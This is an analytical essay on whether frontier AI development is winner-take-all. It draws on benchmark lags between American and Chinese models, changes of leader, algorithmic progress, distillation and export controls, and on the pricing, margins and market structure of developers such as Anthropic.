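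This uncertainty matters more for some race arguments than for others. Lags between public models are a fair guide to commercial leads, because a company that sells access to its models earns little from one it hasn't released. But if a decisive strategic advantage comes from AI that does AI research, the models a developer has internally matter most, and a growing lead there might not appear in public scores for months.

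### Are the lags shrinking?

Leads shrank after GPT-4 and have gone up and down since. The count below uses Epoch AI's published scores to measure how long a Chinese developer took to beat each of OpenAI's main record-setting models. It requires a higher score outright, so it gives GPT-4 a longer lead than the 14 months that Epoch AI found.

| OpenAI model | Release | First Chinese model with a higher score | Lag in months |
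|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

China's lag behind America roughly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, then fell most of the way back. Whether America seems to be pulling away or China catching up therefore depends on whether one looks at the months before or after January 2026.

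Other measurements also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months by the middle of 2026. But it warned that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April that followers might not repeat so quickly. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind both models in October.

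Raschka's figures show no clear trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, which put it about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

A steady lag can support either side of the argument over whether the race is winner-take-all. Another developer offers each new capability within months, which is bad for a leader that hopes to keep profiting from one breakthrough. But a follower that is always five months behind never catches the leader. How much a permanent five-month lead is worth depends on what customers will pay for the newest model and what a state could do with it.

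A five-month lead also amounts to more than twice as many points on Epoch AI's index as it did before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier advanced by about six points a year then, and it now advances by 14.

### Who holds the top place

Lags among the leading American companies are shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, while the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to the start of July 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

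Those figures count models, though, and eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing its own leader with a newer one. Counting companies gives a different picture. In Epoch AI's scores the lead passed from one company to another nine times up to June 2026:

| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 |
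| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 180 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ended OpenAI's last spell at the top on 9 June 2026. By then, OpenAI had led for 86% of the time since GPT-4, and no rival had held the top place for as long as three months. This is the best evidence in the record for a lasting technical lead, but the "seven weeks at the top" figure doesn't show it.

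But some of the leads were small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, but each score was uncertain by several points, so some of the changes of leader in the table may be noise. OpenAI's long spells in the lead also include times when a rival was almost level. In February 2026, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then eight weeks old.

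The lead has changed more quickly since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead by mid-September, and in October it was tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on 9 November, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newest model as the top two on the index.

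A company that has been falling behind for months can also recover with a single release. Google led in November 2025, but in early September 2026 its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed six months earlier. On 13 October Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 and tied with Claude Fable 5.1, then six weeks old.

Which company leads also depends on the work, so for most of 2026 a buyer could reasonably have named two leaders rather than the single winner a winner-take-all race needs. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks in fields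 such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering.

### A forecast from 2023

In April 2023, AIwire (2023) relayed a TechCrunch report about a document Anthropic was using to raise $300 million. Anthropic told investors that its future models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

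Anthropic's forecast is easier to check than most statements of the winner-take-all assumption because it has a date. The best model of 2025 on Epoch AI's index was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in April 2026, as did Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, which anyone could soon download. Anthropic is itself the most awkward counterexample to its forecast. It set no record on the index between June 2024 and June 2026, so judging by 2025 models, it should have been among the companies left behind, but it then took the lead.

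The forecast refers to "companies", so perhaps Anthropic meant that a small group would leave everyone else behind. That version has been more accurate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set every record since GPT-4, and no newcomer has joined them. In July 2026 the best models from Meta and from Elon Musk's company xAI were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index, further behind than Moonshot's. Still, a group that leads by a few months is within reach, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 64 days of the frontier in November.

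The other defence of the forecast is that the "subsequent cycles" have only just begun. It could still come true if the leading companies start to pull away, but public scores up to December 2026 show no sustained widening of their lead.

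## How do followers catch up, and what could stop them?

Chinese developers stay within months of the public frontier with far less computing power than their American rivals, because reaching a capability second takes fewer resources than reaching it first. A follower already knows that the capability is possible and can often find out how the leader achieved it.

### Doing more with fewer chips

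Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress, though the usual name is algorithmic progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. It assumes that capability equals k log F + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of extra computing power, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Models in one family share their algorithms and differ in size, so the paper estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which reduces the operations needed for the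 same capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

If everyone can use each improvement immediately and nobody's computing power changes, a follower with 1/R of the leader's computing power matches today's leader after ln R / ln 6 years. That is about seven months for a follower with a third of the leader's computing power, and about 15 months for one with a tenth.

The true rate could be very different. Estimates across the three Llama families range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. At threefold a year, the rate an older study found for 2012 to 2023, the two followers would need 12 and 25 months.

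Catching up may also be faster than progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far. It finds that the computing power needed for a given level falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, even the follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need only seven months to catch up. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected in a comment on the post that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor algorithms with more computing power. Shah accepts that later models will match such a model with much less computing power. A leader that uses computing power wastefully is therefore easier to catch than an efficient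 one.

Small followers may benefit less from each improvement. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If the follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power gained only fourfold a year, it would need 20 months instead of 15 to match today's leader.

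Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and attributed it to fast algorithmic progress. A co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. If he is right, a follower has less room to improve on the efficiency of Claude's training than on that of Grok's.

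Some of the gains come after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A follower that learns this later training can apply it to a model it already has or one it downloads.

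### Published methods, open weights and staff

Methods spread even when the leader publishes nothing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. The paper divides the history of language models into eras of larger models, reasoning, and agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. In each new era, open-weight developers took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

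Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and matching the first closed model of an era doesn't necessarily mean catching up, because closed developers have usually released better models by then. But the cycle explains why a breakthrough rarely keeps its inventor ahead for long. DeepSeek-R1, for example, rivalled OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, at a thirtieth of the cost, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

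Open weights save followers even more work, and the borrowing goes in both directions. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. But a developer that downloads a model only draws level with its publisher, and has to make its own improvements to reach the closed frontier.

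Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for the lead. Some transfers are alleged crimes. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions that a former Google engineer was indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such cases show that staff can pass knowledge to followers, but nobody has a good estimate of how many months this saves them.

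### How much does distillation explain?

In distillation, a strong model answers questions or shows how to complete a task, and a developer trains another model on the results. The follower pays for each answer once and can then reuse it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

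American officials say that Chinese companies use distillation on a far larger scale. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers to hide their identity and shared premium subscriptions among teams to save money. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

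Chinese officials had already answered a similar complaint at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

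There is little doubt that the practice is common. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in testimony to the US Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of it. People disagree about how much it helps. The same US official said that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, likewise called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, in a remark quoted by Just Security.

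Public data cannot separate these causes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) looked for a moment when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since autumn 2025. But scaling01 does not trust this as a measure of distillation, because Chinese companies may also have focused on the skills that public tests reward, or been lucky.

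The amount of text involved suggests that distillation explains only part of how followers catch up. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion from Claude or GPT cannot replace that stage. Those tokens can be very valuable later, when a developer is teaching a model to reason or write code, because worked solutions to hard problems are scarce. The cost of training also limits what distillation can do. Reuters notes that distillation does not reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

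Leaders can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. The US government has promised to help, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that its plan will worry Chinese developers much. A leader that sells to millions of customers will struggle to keep every rival from getting access to its models.

### Chips, money and export controls

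A well-funded follower can afford one training run. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for nearly four months if each worked at 40% of its top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $140 million, and the developer would not have to build a data centre first.

A follower also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, and the largest models need more computation. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's disclosure covered "most" of its models, so its biggest may have taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and guesses that algorithms found since then cut the operations needed to a third. If he is right, a follower with those algorithms could match that model with 10^26 operations, but would need more to match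 Claude Fable 5.2.

Even so, the disclosure weakens the idea that a shortage of chips can keep followers out. backslashN, who started the discussion, called it bad news for international agreements that would slow the spread of AI by monitoring computing power. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than people had thought.

Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If sixfold algorithmic progress each year were China's only means of catching up, the formula above would put it 13 months behind. If computing power on both sides also grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide additions have since 2024, the predicted lag falls to about nine months.

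The measured average lag is seven months, a little shorter than the calculated one. Distillation or slightly faster algorithmic progress may explain the difference, but the calculation is too rough to establish which, since no country puts all its chips into one training run. Still, it shows that the lag could be only months despite a large American advantage in chips, even without much distillation.

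OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each get enough computing power to challenge the other two, so the concentration of chips in the United States protects the country's lead better than it protects any one company's lead over its rivals.

Export controls are meant to preserve the imbalance. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. These limits raise the cost of every experiment and training run, but they also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to distil American models. The limits may have a greater effect after a model is finished. As scaling01 argues, a country with a million of the newest chips can run many more copies of an equally good model, and at higher speeds, than a country with older hardware. China could therefore build a model that matches an American one on every test and still be able to do much less with it.

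### What would turn months into years?

Secrecy can delay the spread of the leader's discoveries to a follower, or prevent it altogether. The table compares these two effects for a follower that starts with a third of the leader's computing power, when the leader's algorithms improve sixfold a year. It also includes a case in which export controls or lack of money freeze the follower's supply of chips. In the other cases, both sides' computing power stays constant.

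| What the follower faces | Months to match today's leader | Months to match the leader of one year from now | Months to match the leader of two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods spread at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Every method spreads after six months | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| None of the leader's methods spread, and the follower's own improve threefold a year | 12 | 20 | 27 |
| Methods spread at once, but only the leader's computing power grows, by 2.5-fold a year | 7 | 13 | 20 |

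A delay increases the follower's lag once, by the length of the delay. A lasting difference in the rate of improvement is more serious, because each new leading model takes longer to match than the last. If the follower's chips stay frozen, the lag reaches about two years for models that the leader trains three years from now. If the follower gets none of the leader's methods, the lag reaches that length for models trained less than two years from now.

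But complete secrecy is hard to sustain. Companies can hide details such as the size of a training run, and McCandlish says that publishing Anthropic's figures hurts the company competitively. But they also hire each other's staff and sell access to their models, and rivals can see from a product what is possible. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that nothing stays secret forever. A total freeze on chips is also unlikely while China can make some of its own. A partial freeze would have a smaller effect. For example, if the leader's advantage in computing power doubled every year, the lag would grow by less than five months a year.

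Withholding the strongest models closes off more channels at once, because rivals cannot distil a model or study its behaviour if they cannot use it. Anthropic has at least three such models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the latest scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. However, a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales that could pay for more chips, and rivals can still make the same discoveries themselves.

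Of these obstacles, secrecy combined with more computing power is the most likely to keep followers years behind, especially if the leader's unreleased models help it find new methods faster than rivals can. Nothing comparable has happened so far.

### Matching and overtaking

In the worked example, the follower never overtakes the leader. It takes seven months to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader has used the same improvements to advance further. The follower could overtake only if it had more computing power than the leader or better methods of its own, or if the leader slowed down.

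scaling01 measures China's lag in two ways: how long ago the leader had China's present abilities, and how long China will need to reach the leader's present ones. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put the first at about five months. But the fitted trend suggested that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April, until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Moonshot may have beaten this forecast. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later model than Mythos Preview, on Artificial Analysis's index, although scaling01's forecast used Epoch AI's index.

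Most of these channels help a follower match the leader more than overtake it. Distillation gives the follower examples of what the leader's model can already do, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a developer that discovers a better algorithm can use it to pass the leader. The leading American companies have the chips and researchers to do this, which helps explain why they overtake each other while the Chinese companies mostly follow.

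## Does the leader keep high prices and profits?

A follower can reduce the leader's profits without winning many customers. Once the follower's model is good enough to use instead, the leader can't charge a premium much larger than customers think the difference in quality is worth. By 2026, competition and falling costs had made older capabilities very cheap. But Anthropic, which published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public, still earned far more from its models than it spent running them.

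### The most a leader can charge

Suppose a follower charges $1 for a task, roughly its running cost. The leader's model does the task better, and a customer who values the improvement at $3 will pay the leader up to $4. If the task costs the leader $2 to run, its margin can be as high as $2. If the follower improves until the leader's advantage is worth only $1, the leader can charge no more than $2 and its margin disappears. Economists call the highest price that still keeps customers from switching a limit price. The leader's margin at that price is the follower's price, plus the value of the leader's better quality, minus the leader's running cost.

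The value of a better model depends on how much a failure costs. If a failed task takes $20 of an employee's time to fix, a model that fails 15 percentage points less often saves an average of $3 per task. If a failure costs 20 cents, the same model saves 3 cents. A leader can therefore lose the market for simple work but keep the one for difficult work.

Lower running costs don't by themselves reduce the leader's margin, and its profits can grow even as prices fall sharply across the industry. If all running costs fell to a tenth, the follower would charge $0.10 and the leader would pay $0.20. If customers still valued the better quality at $3, the leader could charge $3.10 and earn $2.90, more than before.

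Some followers don't need to cover their costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) estimates that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers, with lenders covering the difference. The analyst Patience notes in *Patience on AI* (2026) that Meta offers one model for sale and another for free, but earns no direct income from either. A leader can't count on such rivals to raise their prices to a profitable level, but subsidies can end. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes as the first list-price increase for an open-weight model.

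### Old capabilities and new ones

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier *How persistent is the inference cost burden* put the fall at five- to tenfold. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

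How fast prices fall depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, which works out at about threefold a year. Epoch AI also warns that the fall may slow, because a model can shrink only so far before it loses the capability.

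These figures all track a capability after someone has achieved it. The price of running the newest frontier models, by contrast, has risen three- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. One reason is that reasoning models write much more text before they answer, so a customer's bill can grow even if the price per token stays the same. A developer could therefore charge more for each new frontier model while its older ones lost almost all their value.

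In September 2026 the companies at the frontier cut prices too. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cost top business customers half as much as earlier versions. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released on the same day, cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was soon tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, so the cuts were not limited to outdated products. The OpenAI and Anthropic releases also wiped out much of the price advantage of xAI's Grok 4.7, which had launched as a bargain a day earlier.

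Mills also notes that lower prices have increased usage so much that total spending on AI is rising. This raises revenue but not necessarily profit. If the leader in the earlier example cut its price from $4 to $3, its margin would fall from $2 to $1 per task. It would then have to sell twice as many tasks to earn the same profit, even though doing so would raise its revenue by half.

### Who sells the best value?

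If AI were becoming a commodity, we would expect open-weight models to offer the best value, since competing hosts can sell the same model. On 1 September 2026, they came close to doing so. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of its price, and two points below Claude Fable 5, at 30% of its price.

By the end of October, closed models seemed to have regained most of this ground. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of the cost of running GPT-5. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of the budgets in June, but at only 3% on 31 October. Village attributes most of the change to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

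Village sells software that works inside Claude and ChatGPT, and nobody independent appears to have repeated its October comparison. The figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, predate OpenAI's autumn releases, so they neither confirm nor contradict that comparison. Mills supports one part of the account, the halving of Luna's price. The exact share depends heavily on the range of budgets, and Village's own figure rises from 3% to 16% when that range is wider. Village also uses hosted-service prices, although an open-weight model can be cheaper to run on a customer's own computers.

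The shift may not last either. In Village's data, open-weight models were the best choice for 7% of budgets in June 2025 and 52% three months later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro four days after the October count.

Even if Village is right, closed models regained the lead partly by becoming cheaper. Patience argues that open-weight models don't need a large market share to set the price. The same is true of the follower in the worked example, which may sell nothing if the leader charges $3.99 but still keeps the leader from charging $10.

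The mechanism also helps explain why people paid more than three times as much for Fable 5 as for a model two points behind it. Models with similar average scores can differ more on valuable work. Mozilla reports that on a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, so judges would be expected to prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The leading models are harder to tell apart in everyday conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Anthropic, in first place, only 22 Elo points ahead of OpenAI, in fourth, so a user would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

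### Anthropic's margins

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A business can have that much revenue and still make no profit, so the margin is more informative.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, was therefore about 85%. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

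A year earlier, Anthropic's gross margin was roughly 12%. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and Kahn's growth rate implies that serving customers cost about $1.02 billion. The margin therefore grew about sevenfold as cheap substitutes multiplied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models had already become a commodity.

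But gross margin leaves out the cost of developing models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts that expense at $6.5 billion more than the cost of serving customers over the same six months. Most of the difference went to research and training new models. If Anthropic had sold its services at the cost of running them, as a pure commodity business would, its sales would have left nothing to pay for this work.

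Anthropic went from an operating profit to a $567m operating loss in the third quarter. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) with ratios from the data company Sacra. The spending on computing is calculated from the revenue and the ratio.

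| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

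Almost 80 cents of every extra dollar of revenue went to extra computing. Anthropic says $5 billion of its computing costs in the quarter came from short-term deals, which are significantly more expensive than its long-term ones. Another $2 billion of its expenses came from matching employees' donations to charity. Without that $2 billion, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin in the table excludes the donation-matching charges and share-based pay.

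The shortage of chips was therefore a larger cause of the loss than rivals' prices. It meant that suppliers of computing power collected some of the money that Anthropic's customers paid. A leader well ahead of its competitors can still lose some of its profits to the companies that rent it chips.

### Profits that need renewing

By August 2026, rivals offered good substitutes for at least part of what Anthropic sells, which tested whether it could keep its margin. Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They added that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the model that caused a similar alarm in January 2025.

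Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half that quarter, and its adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars. But Nolan finds that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or roughly a tenth of what the growth in usage added. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', which would fit the limit-price mechanism. Mowshowitz also mentions the season as a possible cause, and one quarter of data isn't enough to separate the two.

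So the margin didn't disappear when substitutes arrived, but this is an early result. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in September, eight days before the quarter ended, so the fourth quarter will be the first to show the full effect.

How quickly customers abandon old models matters more for the size of the prize. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Many customers were probably moving from one Claude model to a better one, so the older models might have kept earning money if Anthropic had released nothing new, but rivals would still have released new models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open-weight models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a company can't easily hold its market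 with a fixed level of capability, and has to keep improving its models or offer better services around them.

As an invented example, suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running cost until good substitutes appear, and nothing after that. With a four-month lead the developer loses $1 billion, and with a seven-month lead it gains $2 billion. Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier fall close to this range, so a small change in the lag could determine whether a frontier model pays for itself.

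In practice the income doesn't stop so suddenly. OpenAI and Anthropic often match each other within weeks, yet Anthropic has had an 85% margin. Each company's models are better at some kinds of work, and some customers may stay out of habit or because switching is expensive.

### Why a few companies survive

High development costs limit how many companies can stay at the frontier. The economist John Sutton explained the general problem in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In a simple version, customers spend a fixed total S on a product, and N identical firms each choose how much to sell. Each firm then has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of it after running costs, so it earns S/N² before development costs. If developing the product costs each firm F, firms enter as long as S/N² is at least F, so the market has room for about √(S/F) firms.

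Say customers spend $100 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each firm $10 billion. Three firms would earn $11.1 billion each, enough to cover that cost. With four, each would earn only $6.3 billion, so the fourth stays out. If the market grows to $400 billion and the cost doesn't change, six firms can cover it.

Sutton's main point was that the development cost often does change. When a better product draws many customers, firms in a growing market spend more on research to win them. If the cost of staying at the frontier also rises fourfold, to $40 billion, the larger market still has room for only three firms.

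AI spending has risen in this way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its revenue grew even faster over the past year, which by Sutton's formula should have made room for more competitors. According to Patience, Meta did release its first frontier model in October. But in the third quarter Anthropic's computing costs grew by 77% and its revenue by 47%, so the room for competitors may be shrinking again.

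The formula assumes that every firm sells the same thing, which is clearly wrong here. With three firms it predicts a gross margin of 33%, but Anthropic's was 85%, probably because a frontier model has few close substitutes for the most demanding work. Followers can enter the rest of the market far more cheaply, but they have to charge close to their running cost.

A price war could make the market more concentrated. If two firms sell identical products and undercut each other until prices only cover running costs, neither recovers what it spent on development, and one may eventually give up. The survivor can then raise its prices. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra similarly warn that, despite fierce competition between the leading AI developers, economies of scale could tip the market towards one of them. So falling prices today are weak evidence that the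 market will stay competitive.

Open-weight models make such a monopoly harder to exploit, because the survivor would still compete with the last models its rivals published. It could charge a high price only for the improvements it had made since then.

Long-term contracts could make a price war worse. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Paying that would take 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Tully examined $630 billion of such contracts and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers have committed to much less and that many can leave with little or no notice.

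Using chips that a company must pay for anyway adds little to its costs. If $1.50 of the leader's $2 running cost were rent on such chips, the leader would be better off selling at any price above $0.50 than leaving the chips idle. In a slump, several companies with spare capacity could therefore cut prices well below what they need to meet their commitments. Anthropic's filing lists being forced to cut token prices among the risks to investors.

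### Monopoly, oligopoly or commodity?

The market looks most like an oligopoly, in which a few large companies sell the best models and many other suppliers sell cheaper ones. Older capabilities behave like commodities. The newest ones earn large margins, but more than one company can offer them.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Patience reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion in earlier reports. The comparison is rough, because an annualised figure can be one month's revenue multiplied by 12 and the companies count revenue differently. Even on these figures, OpenAI earns about three quarters as much revenue as Anthropic. Without comparable accounts for OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether its margins are as high as Anthropic's. OpenAI had held the technical lead for most of the time since GPT-4, so being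 first didn't guarantee it the most revenue.

Investors expect large profits. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the November share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which is about 150 times its annual adjusted operating profit at the third-quarter rate. That price makes sense only if profits grow enormously and last. It doesn't require Anthropic to be the sole winner, however, and Mills describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as having multitrillion-dollar valuations.

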